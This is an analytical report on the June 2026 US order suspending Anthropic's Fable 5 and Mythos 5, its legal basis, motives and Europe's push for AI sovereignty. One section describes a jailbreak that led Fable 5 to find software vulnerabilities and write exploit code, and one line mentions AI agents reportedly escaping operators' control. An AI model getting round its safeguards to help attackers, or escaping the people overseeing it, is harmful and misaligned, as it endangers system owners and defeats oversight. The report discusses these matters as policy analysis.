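# The June 2026 US cutoff of Anthropic's models and the EU's case for AI sovereignty at Dublin

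## The June cutoff and the Dublin meeting in outline

On 12 June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off that evening for every customer, including Americans. The government lifted the order on 30 June. On 13 November the leaders of the European Union's 27 member states met in Dublin for their first discussion devoted to artificial intelligence. António Costa, who chairs their meetings as president of the European Council, had announced that they would discuss how the EU could strengthen its "competitiveness and AI sovereignty".

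Press reports often mention the two events together. The Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News, in *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026), said the cutoff had caused "jitters" about Europe's dependence on American technology, then described the Dublin agenda. It did not claim that one had led to the other. The cutoff may have caused the EU's turn to AI sovereignty, sped up a turn already under way, or only provided a vivid example for plans that European politicians would have pursued anyway.

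### How a supplier can switch off an AI model

An advanced AI model is a very large set of numbers that its developer produces through training. Running one takes racks of specialised chips, and most customers never hold a copy. They send requests over the internet to a data centre, where computers run the model and send back the answers. Because these customers rely on the supplier to answer each request, the supplier can withdraw the model just by no longer answering.

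The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded when he lost access to Fable 5. After reading Anthropic's announcement, he set a script to send the model the word "hi" about once a minute. At 6:57 pm Pacific time the model returned a greeting. At 6:59 the same command returned an error advising him to use Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. This was a little over four and a half hours after the order reached the company, at 5:21 pm Eastern time according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers who bought the model through other companies lost access too. When Anthropic announced the model's return in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it listed the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the channels it still had to restore.

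The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download them and run the model without further permission. A government can forbid the developer to publish the next version, but it has no simple way to recall copies already on servers abroad. The user, however, has to find the chips, electricity and staff.

In June the US government used an export control, a rule that requires government permission to provide goods, software or technology to foreigners. US law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so the order could cover a French engineer in California as well as a bank in Frankfurt, and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The Commerce Department had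 fairly regularly sent private letters to American firms about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

Europeans already feared a "kill switch", a supposed American power to turn off technology that others rely on. Five days after the order, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, for the broadcaster Euronews, that the cutoff had confirmed those fears. It did confirm that Washington can make an American company withdraw an online model from Europeans within hours. But the order did not single out Europe, and Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. Fable 5 had also been on the market for only three days, so few hospitals, ministries or other users can have had a critical dependency on it by 12 June, meaning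 reliance on an outside supplier for something essential that cannot be replaced quickly. Europeans were worried about a similar order against a model they had used for years.

### What the leaders could decide in Dublin

The European Council consists of the 27 national leaders, its president and the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It sets the EU's political direction but does not pass laws. The Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of national ministers, have to agree on the text. The two councils are often confused because their names are similar, and the Dublin meeting added to the confusion. Ireland hosted the leaders because it held the six-month rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, but Costa chaired the meeting as president of the European Council.

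Costa, a former prime minister of Portugal, has no vote in the European Council, and much of his influence comes from choosing what the leaders discuss. In *Informal EU leaders' retreat of 12 February 2026*, his invitation to an earlier informal meeting, Costa (2026) recalled that he had chosen defence as the theme of a similar meeting the year before. He said that meeting had given European defence "a strong boost" and that he wanted to give competitiveness "the same political impulse". The choice of AI for Dublin follows the same approach.

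At a regular summit, the leaders agree on written conclusions, which are not legally binding but which the Commission and the ministers generally act on. An informal meeting normally ends without written conclusions. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU described the Dublin format as one for "open political discussion and strategic reflection" in *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*.

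The day before the meeting, Carolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit*, wrote that the leaders would discuss first competitiveness and AI sovereignty, then the risks of AI and international cooperation on governing it. They also spent part of the day on peace talks over Ukraine. Afterwards, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported, Costa said that Europe needed to adopt AI faster, reduce critical dependencies and raise more public and private investment, and that the leaders would return to the subject in February 2027. He looked to the EU's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, for much of the public money. National governments were still arguing over that budget's competitiveness spending when the leaders met, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*. Any policy that the cutoff produced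 would therefore be in the proposals and budgets around the meeting, not in a decision taken at Dublin.

### Two senses of AI sovereignty

AI sovereignty is the ability to develop, run and use AI without an outside government or company being able to stop it. Politicians and experts differ on how much self-sufficiency this requires.

In a narrow sense, a European organisation has sovereignty over an AI system if nobody outside Europe can switch it off, wherever the system came from. An American or Chinese open-weight model would qualify if it ran in Lyon on servers that a European company owned and operated. In a wide sense, Europe has AI sovereignty when Europeans build the models, the data centres and, for the most ambitious advocates, the chips. A system can meet one definition without meeting the other. If a French company trained a model and ran it only on an American firm's cloud, Europe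 would have built the model, but an order from Washington might still stop it.

The European Council's stated aims for Dublin covered both senses. Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) summarised the aims as strengthening competitiveness, "reducing technological dependencies" and "developing its own AI capabilities". Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, said in Dublin that Europe would need at least €500 billion of investment for its broader technological sovereignty. That figure is for the wide sense, and keeping a stock of open-weight models ready on European servers would presumably cost a small fraction of it.

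The June cutoff is direct evidence of a narrow problem, because a supplier did switch off a model on a foreign government's order. It is much weaker evidence that Europe should build a complete AI industry. That case also rests on growth, jobs and the wish to have leading AI firms under European supervision, which would all still be reasons even if the US government had never written to Anthropic.

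### Chronology

The June dates below come from Anthropic's two statements. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) also reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The G7 remark comes from The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026), and the July entry comes from a notice by the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

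- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defence partners.
- 12 June: The US Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and the company disables both models for everyone.
- 17 June: At the G7 summit in Evian, France, von der Leyen calls for the EU and the US to be "strong partners in AI".
- 26 June: The US government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.
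- 30 June: The US government lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day.
- 21 July: Politico reports that Costa plans a first leaders' debate on AI in October, November or December.
- 3 November: Costa invites the leaders to Dublin and announces AI as the focus.
- 13 November: The leaders meet in Dublin.

Hürriyet Daily News reported that the cutoff lasted two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* called it a "roughly three-week freeze". The order was lifted after 18 days, according to Anthropic's dates.

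### Timing, wording and policies

The cutoff may have affected when the EU's leaders held their debate, how Costa and others framed it, or the policies the EU is pursuing. These are separate claims, and some may be true without the others.

The order could have influenced Costa's plan, which Politico reported 39 days later. Semafor, relaying Politico's interpretation, attributed the decision to a realisation that AI had become a matter of "national security and geopolitical influence". Costa's invitation to the regular summit of 18 and 19 June, held in the middle of the cutoff, listed competitiveness, the budget, Ukraine, the Middle East, migration and illicit drugs, but did not mention AI (Costa, 2026, *European Council of 18-19 June 2026*). Such agendas take shape weeks ahead, so the omission does not show how the leaders reacted to the order, but it suggests that AI was not yet among the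 main topics Costa wanted them to discuss.

Other facts suggest that the EU was already planning an autumn of AI events before the cutoff, and a leaders' debate would have fitted naturally among them. Carolan described the Dublin meeting as "long-planned", although a date can be fixed long before a theme, and the Irish Presidency's notice of the meeting names no theme. The European Commission's *European AI Innovation Month* is stronger evidence. Under that title the Commission and the Irish Presidency scheduled a series of AI events from 14 October to 17 November, following an announcement by Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, at an AI summit in India. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) dates that summit to February, four months before anyone outside Anthropic's circle of testers and partners had used Fable 5.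 The reason Costa gave in his invitation, quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026), was "the rapid pace of AI development". A planning paper from before 12 June that already proposed a leaders' debate on AI would rule out the cutoff as the cause of the debate. An official's account that named the cutoff in explaining Costa's choice of theme would be strong evidence for the opposite conclusion.

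Judging whether the cutoff changed the EU's wording requires comparing texts from before and after June. The vocabulary of sovereignty was in use earlier. In February Virkkunen's title was already Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, and in June Bertuzzi wrote of "yet another boost" to the EU's technology sovereignty agenda, which implies earlier boosts. The word's appearance in November is therefore weak evidence that the cutoff had an effect. It would be stronger evidence if Costa or the Commission had referred to the cutoff by name, or if their use of the word had moved towards the narrow sense, with more about keeping services running and less about catching up with American and Chinese companies.

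An effect on policies is the hardest of the three to establish, because a proposal can address the problem that the cutoff exposed and still predate the cutoff. Stanciuc reports that an earlier Commission programme promised €20 billion for AI gigafactories, the EU's planned very large computing centres, and von der Leyen spoke in Dublin of about €30 billion. The two figures may not count the same public and private money, and even a real increase would still need to be linked to the June cutoff. A measure shaped by the cutoff would probably include some provision for losing an American supplier, such as a European fallback or a rule on what public bodies may buy.

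Other shocks that year complicate all three comparisons. Carolan writes that in October Elon Musk's SpaceX slowed the satellite links of Ukraine's drones, which led Ukraine and its European allies to look for a replacement for infrastructure that Musk controls. Stanciuc mentions a year of incidents in which AI agents escaped their operators' control. Either of these, or the budget talks, could have contributed to a change between June and November, so the timing alone cannot show that the cutoff caused it.

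## What the US order did, according to the documents

Later press summaries often get the US order wrong. The main records of it are three letters that Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, sent to Anthropic on 12, 26 and 30 June, and the company's own statements. The government did not publish the first letter. Reuters reporters saw a copy on 15 June and, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published it the next day. Outsiders know the two later letters mainly from passages that journalists and lawyers quoted.

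### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that could help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and fix software flaws.

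On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to that conversation. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

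The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios the government had spent hours, starting early in the day, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without describing it. Anthropic left the models running. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and Fable 5 was off by about 10 pm.

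Some later accounts, including *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the American law firm Spencer Fane, say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the letter. In Axios's timeline, the 90-minute deadline came with the phone call. The letter took effect immediately.

### The licence requirement

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports of civilian technology with possible military uses. One provision of the act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried the Reuters report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

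He combined it with § 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under the act. The provision lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can impose this requirement on one company and not its competitors by sending it a private letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter.

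This procedure is fast because few people have to approve the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported in July. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to sign off on "is informed" letters. In a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked whether Lutnick had bypassed the consultation and public notice that § 4817 requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

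The order formally imposed a licence requirement rather than an outright ban. Anthropic could apply for licences through the government's usual online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS replaced it with another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Until a licence arrived, however, the order had the same effect as a ban, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it.

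The requirement applied to moving either model out of the United States, between foreign countries, or within one, and to deemed exports inside the United States. The regulations define foreign persons as individuals who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, along with companies and other bodies incorporated abroad. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) was therefore slightly wrong to report that the government had limited the models to US citizens, since foreign nationals with green cards could still use them, though those on temporary work visas could not.

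The order treated all foreign nationals alike, whether Polish, Canadian or Chinese, although the military-intelligence rule behind it concerns a short list of countries. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The order did not single out Europeans, and European firms could still use Opus 4.8, OpenAI's models and their American cloud services, so accounts of the US "cutting off Europe" are inaccurate.

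### Why Americans lost access too

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the letter did not require a general shutdown. Americans in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to tell which users were American.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States. Requests to an online model come from accounts, which often belong to companies with staff of many nationalities. Many requests never pass through Anthropic's website. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned customers that a coding tool, a sales platform or an automated agent might be calling the models in the background on behalf of a foreign employee. To block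 only the people the order covered, Anthropic would have had to check the users of other firms' products as well as its own that same evening.

Reddie (2026) suggested in passing, in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, that the shutdown may also have had a political use, because American customers who lost the model had a reason to press the government to back down. The practical explanation is strong enough without the political one, and Commerce's later action supports it. When Lutnick restored access for some organisations on 26 June, he also exempted their foreign employees, so nobody had to sort an approved organisation's staff by nationality.

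### Whether answering a prompt counts as an export

Fable 5 stayed on Anthropic's and its partners' servers, and a user in Lyon received only text. The order could apply to that user only if giving someone access to a model counts as exporting or releasing it, and most of the lawyers who wrote about the letter doubted that it does.

Much of their case came from Commerce's earlier positions. Mayer Brown cited three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress had introduced the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, a bill that would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Harvard Law Review added that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The regulations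 also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The government's best argument concerns distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. If a rival can copy much of what a model does this way, access to the model gives away some of the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But a rival can also laboriously copy technology from object code, which the rules leave out, so the argument works only if Commerce treats models more strictly than ordinary software.

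Harvard Law Review credits the law professor Alan Rozenshtein with another theory, that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop some other controlled item. This would avoid the problem of access, since the user does receive the answer. Lutnick's letter instead applied to the models as a whole and identified no other item that their answers might help someone build.

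Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, while the case was still pending. In practice, the legal doubts did not protect anyone who lost access in June, because Anthropic had complied within five hours and a lawsuit takes much longer.

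### The dispute over Fable 5's safeguards

Lutnick's letter cited the legal standard he considered met, a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but gave few facts to support it. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by News Times, reported that he had not explained why the restrictions were necessary. Officials gave Anthropic a more specific reason orally, saying they knew of a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of getting around the model's safeguards.

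Amazon's researchers had found a bypass that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The administration feared that such a bypass would give ordinary users the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5's vetted users.

Anthropic replied that the finding was real but minor. In its 12 June statement, it wrote that the demonstrated vulnerabilities were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later tested this and reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried could reproduce the attack code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners denied Chinese military intelligence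 very little, at least with this technique.

Anthropic also objected to the standard that the order implied. It argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities at once, in thousands of hours of testing. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so under a transparent process set out in law.

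Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what people defending a system would normally ask. But Anthropic had shown her the report, and Anthropic itself had run the tests on other models.

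Administration officials judged the risk by what the underlying model could do. One told Axios that rival models posed no comparable threat because none had reached Mythos's level. On this view, the first bypass's trivial result matters less because the next bypass might produce something more serious. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not address that risk, though its testing for universal jailbreaks partly does. The government has published no technical assessment. Kessler told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce body that tests advanced models, carries out such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved versions of Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI judged the original safeguards that strong, the government's reason for acting on 12 June looks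 weaker, but only Anthropic has described that judgement publicly.

### The partial permission of 26 June

Lutnick's second letter came two weeks after the first (Mayer Brown mistakenly says one week). It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 alone, and only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted the letter's key sentence and noted that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

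The list is not public. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that it includes more than 100 American institutions, among them large companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing before the cutoff, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Herrera and Nolan reported that many of the organisations Anthropic had recently proposed for the programme were overseas. Foreign members therefore had to wait while American ones returned. For four days the US government sorted organisations by country, which the order of 12 June had not done, so this letter supports worries about Europe's place in the queue better than the first did.

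On the same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. The order to Anthropic did not apply to OpenAI.

### The letter of 30 June and its conditions

In the third letter, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, including for deemed exports (quoted in Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). He wrote that BIS had re-evaluated the risk of diversion and that Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

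He also reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers observed that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Customers, whether American or European, had no part in the arrangement.

Anthropic announced further measures the same day. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and warn testers faster about serious jailbreaks. Some of these measures may have been part of the agreement, but Lutnick's three commitments are the only conditions known from the letter.

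Fable 5 began returning to users worldwide on 1 July. The documents are less clear about whether Mythos 5's foreign users regained access. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to widen access to Glasswing's other domestic and international partners, even though it no longer needed a licence to supply them. In an update the next day, it said only that access to both models had returned.

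A few early web reports wrongly dated the restoration to 18 June. The four members of Congress wrote that day about the model's "continued unavailability", and Herrera and Nolan, publishing at 8:22 that evening, described both models as still offline. Lutnick's letter of 26 June would also have made no sense if the restrictions had already been lifted. The mistake may have arisen because, on the 18th, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal and an Anthropic executive in Seoul predicted that the models would be back within days.

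### Rival accounts of the motive

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public version of the administration's case in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". An Axios source similarly blamed a "lack of seriousness" at the company. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) includes an excerpt in which Sacks presents his account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least part of it was second-hand. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Another made a weaker claim to Axios, that officials had known about the launch in advance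 and had not objected.

The jailbreak explains why the government acted that Friday, but concern about China better explains why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and was already restricted to selected partners. Albergotti reported, citing one anonymous source, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched, and that officials were alarmed to find a South Korean telecoms company among Anthropic's new partners.

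Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom denied having ties to China. Its own business in China is small, with seven employees and about $1.9 million of revenue in 2024, but other companies in its parent group have large interests there. Anthropic had cut off SK Telecom's access days before the order, as soon as the White House asked. At that point, officials had not threatened export controls. A company spokesperson also said that the White House never raised Chinese access in the talks about Fable 5.

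The Post's sources were also anonymous, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the paper. The Post's account that the government was already preparing to act makes Amazon's warning look less decisive. Still, Kessler's testimony also suggests that the warning was less decisive. Asked about Jassy's reported contact with the White House, he neither confirmed nor denied it, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

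Other observers suspected revenge. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military work. Sacks denied any connection. The evidence for one is circumstantial, in that an unusually harsh measure came soon after a bitter quarrel. Two weeks later the administration also restrained OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, and this counts against revenge as the whole explanation. The quarrel could still have made officials less patient when Anthropic told them that the jailbreak was minor.

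The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* interpreted the order more broadly, as a sign that Washington wanted state control over the most powerful AI and wanted to keep it from other countries. Some evidence supports the first claim. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for reviewing new models. But he said this after the order, and officials often use precedents they did not set out to create. The Decoder cited no document or official for the second claim.

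The evidence best supports the view that Amazon's report set off the order, and that earlier worries about Chinese access probably made the response more severe and extended it to Mythos 5. Revenge is a possible motive but unproven. The officials involved worked in the White House, the Treasury, Commerce and the intelligence agencies, and may have had different reasons.

### Intent towards Europe

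The passages that journalists and lawyers have quoted from the three letters do not mention Europe. Lutnick could have limited the licence requirement to the countries covered by the military-intelligence rule, or exempted the citizens of allies, but did neither. Officials may have feared that an allied company would pass on its access, as some suspected in the Korean case. They may also have used the broadest wording available on a hurried afternoon, without considering allies.

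A deliberate attempt to deprive Europe would have clashed with the administration's trade policy. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) described a programme, running since July 2025, to sell allies complete packages of American AI, with faster export licences for participating companies. The order worked against that programme by leaving those same allies without a product three days after its launch. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile, which fits a rushed decision better than a plan aimed at Europe.

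No drafts of the first letter, or messages between the officials who wrote it, have become public. Such records would show whether anyone proposed an exemption for allies and why it was left out. European officials complained to Washington about depending on its decisions, and they did not need to know the motive to do so.

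## How far Europe relies on US technology

The European officials who complained to Washington in June were worried about Europe's wider reliance on American technology as well as the two AI models. European organisations buy American technology at nearly every stage between the chip and the finished AI service. Data centres house the chips that do the calculations, and cloud companies rent out this computing capacity over the internet, along with storage and databases. Business software such as email and accounting increasingly runs on those clouds, and so do many AI models. A company can therefore buy European software and still depend on the American cloud that runs it.

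### Market shares, layer by layer

Europe and the United States both depend on Asia for 75 to 90% of semiconductor production, according to Timmers (2022) in *Digital Industrial Policy for Europe*, a study for the Brussels think tank CERRE. This is the usual figure for chips, but it covers only where they are made, not who designs them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the processors used for advanced AI, has them made mainly in Taiwan, so they count as Asian even though Washington can decide who may buy them. Both the Biden and Trump administrations put export controls on AI chips, as Reiners (2026) points out in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*. Europe has large chip companies, including Infineon, STMicroelectronics and ASML, whose machines print advanced chips for manufacturers in Asia and the United States, but none of the three sells a replacement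 for Nvidia's processors.

There is much less evidence on computing capacity. The European Parliament industry committee's *Report on European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2025) says that European companies do not own most of the data centres in Europe, but gives no percentage and no source. A count of data centres would be a poor measure anyway, because it treats a small server hall like a campus built for AI, and the owner of a building often does not own the machines inside. A European count would also miss computing done elsewhere, such as when a company in Milan uses a model that runs in Virginia.

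European providers hold 15% of the European cloud market, according to a report by the Swiss company Proton that TechRadar covered in *A surprising number of them said yes*. The other 85% is not necessarily all American. Worldwide, American companies hold nearly 70% of the market for rented computing infrastructure and European companies barely 10%, according to Spain's IE University. Analysts usually calculate these shares from revenue, which excludes the servers that companies run for themselves and does not distinguish a hospital's patient records from a shop's website.

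The European Parliament's *European Software and Cyber Dependencies* (2025) reports that roughly €264 billion a year, about 1.5% of the EU's GDP, goes to foreign cloud and software suppliers. Some of it pays for "sovereign clouds", which American companies run from data centres in Europe. The Parliament's researchers thought these reduced the risk only partly, because the companies remain under American law wherever their servers are.

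Proton also produced the best-known figure for business software. It checked the public internet records of more than 9,600 listed European companies and found that about three-quarters used an American firm for email. *Most European companies rely on US tech giants to operate their businesses* (Desmarais, 2025) described this as reliance for email and the rest of a company's "tech stack", but the records show only the email. A company that uses Microsoft for email probably uses it for documents and calendars too, but may run its accounts and warehouses on software from SAP, a German company. Proton also left out public bodies and the many unlisted European companies. It competes with American companies in email and file storage, so it benefits when Europeans worry about these numbers.

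Europe's reliance on US technology is hardest to measure for AI models, the layer that the June cutoff affected. Spending figures leave out the open-weight models that companies download for free, while download figures leave out the paid online models that many businesses use. The closest figure comes from the European Commission, which reported in 2023 that the EU accounted for 7% of about €25 billion in yearly equity investment in AI and blockchain companies, and the United States and China together for more than 80%. These shares measure investment rather than use, and they are old for an industry that changes so quickly.

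Marchandon's Reuters report of 22 June, *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, described Europe as having few general-purpose AI providers, led by France's Mistral. Octave Klaba, head of the French cloud company OVHcloud, told Reuters that European open models were "not impressive" and that only Chinese ones were left in open source. He was exaggerating, since Siemens said in the same report that it used Nemotron, an open-weight model from Nvidia. But his complaint shows that a European company avoiding American models may end up with a Chinese one.

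### Where the 80% figure comes from

European politicians often say that the EU relies on foreign countries for over 80% of its digital technology. The figure appears to come from a 2022 University of Bonn paper by Mayer and Lu, *Digital Autonomy?*. *Digital Autonomy?* scores 23 countries on an index from 0 (complete self-sufficiency) to 1 (complete dependence on foreign technology), which is not a measure of import share. In the 2019 data, Italy scored 0.86, France 0.84, Germany 0.82 and Estonia 0.80.

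Each score combines three kinds of data. For trade in equipment, Mayer and Lu divided a country's imports by the sum of its imports and exports. Germany imported $103.7 billion of computers, phones and similar goods and exported $73.2 billion, which gives 0.59. A country that made nearly all its own equipment would still get a 1 on this measure if it imported a little and exported none. For platforms and devices, they used foreign companies' market shares in products such as browsers, search engines, phone operating systems and social media. For patents, they used the share that foreign firms own, which is close to 100% for almost any small country. They did not score cloud services or AI models separately.

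The index also counts suppliers from other EU countries as foreign. When a French company buys software from Germany's SAP, the purchase adds to France's dependence.

In December 2022, Timmers treated the score as a percentage. Citing a chart from Mayer and Lu, he wrote that European countries depended on foreign ones for "over 80% of digital products, services, infrastructures, and intellectual property". The mistake is understandable, because Mayer and Lu themselves explained the scores as a ratio between domestic demand and foreign supply. Timmers added that dependence on the United States had been growing for ten years. He was probably relying on their chart of the gap between each country's score and the American one. That gap widened for Germany and France because the United States had become more self-sufficient, while the two countries' own scores had not changed since 2010.

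The European Commission's *Report on the state of the Digital Decade 2023* applied the figure to the EU as a whole. It gave no source for the figure, though its next sentence, on chips, cites Timmers's study. A figure for the whole EU should exclude trade between EU countries, but the number stayed the same. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, repeated the claim in his 2024 report on competitiveness, which Nextcloud's *The Draghi report* summarises. The Parliament's industry committee repeated it in June 2025, this time with the words "non-EU countries", and so did the full Parliament in a January 2026 resolution, according to IAI, an Italian research institute. IE University makes an even stronger claim, that more than 80% of the digital infrastructure and services Europeans consume "are imported".

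Trade statistics do not support that version. *Openness as Strength* (Bauer, Pandya and du Roy, 2024) charts United Nations data on telecoms, computer and information services for 2021. EU countries imported $228 billion of these services. Of that, $124 billion came from other EU countries and $104 billion (46%) from outside the EU, including $23 billion (10% of the total) from the United States. The paper's text mistakenly describes the whole $228 billion as American. The paper concludes that the EU is not overly dependent on foreign digital services and gains from being open to them.

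But the 10% is too low, because large American technology companies sell to Europe through Irish subsidiaries. When a German firm pays an American company's Irish office, statisticians record trade between two EU countries. Official figures gave the EU a digital trade surplus of $145 billion in 2024, according to Vodafone (2026), whose research institute works with the Bonn team. Once the researchers corrected for American companies in Ireland, the surplus became a deficit, which the University of Bonn (2026) put at more than $350 billion for 2022 to 2024. The Parliament's estimate of €264 billion a year also suggests that the trade data miss a lot, since it is more than twice what the EU officially imported from outside in 2021.

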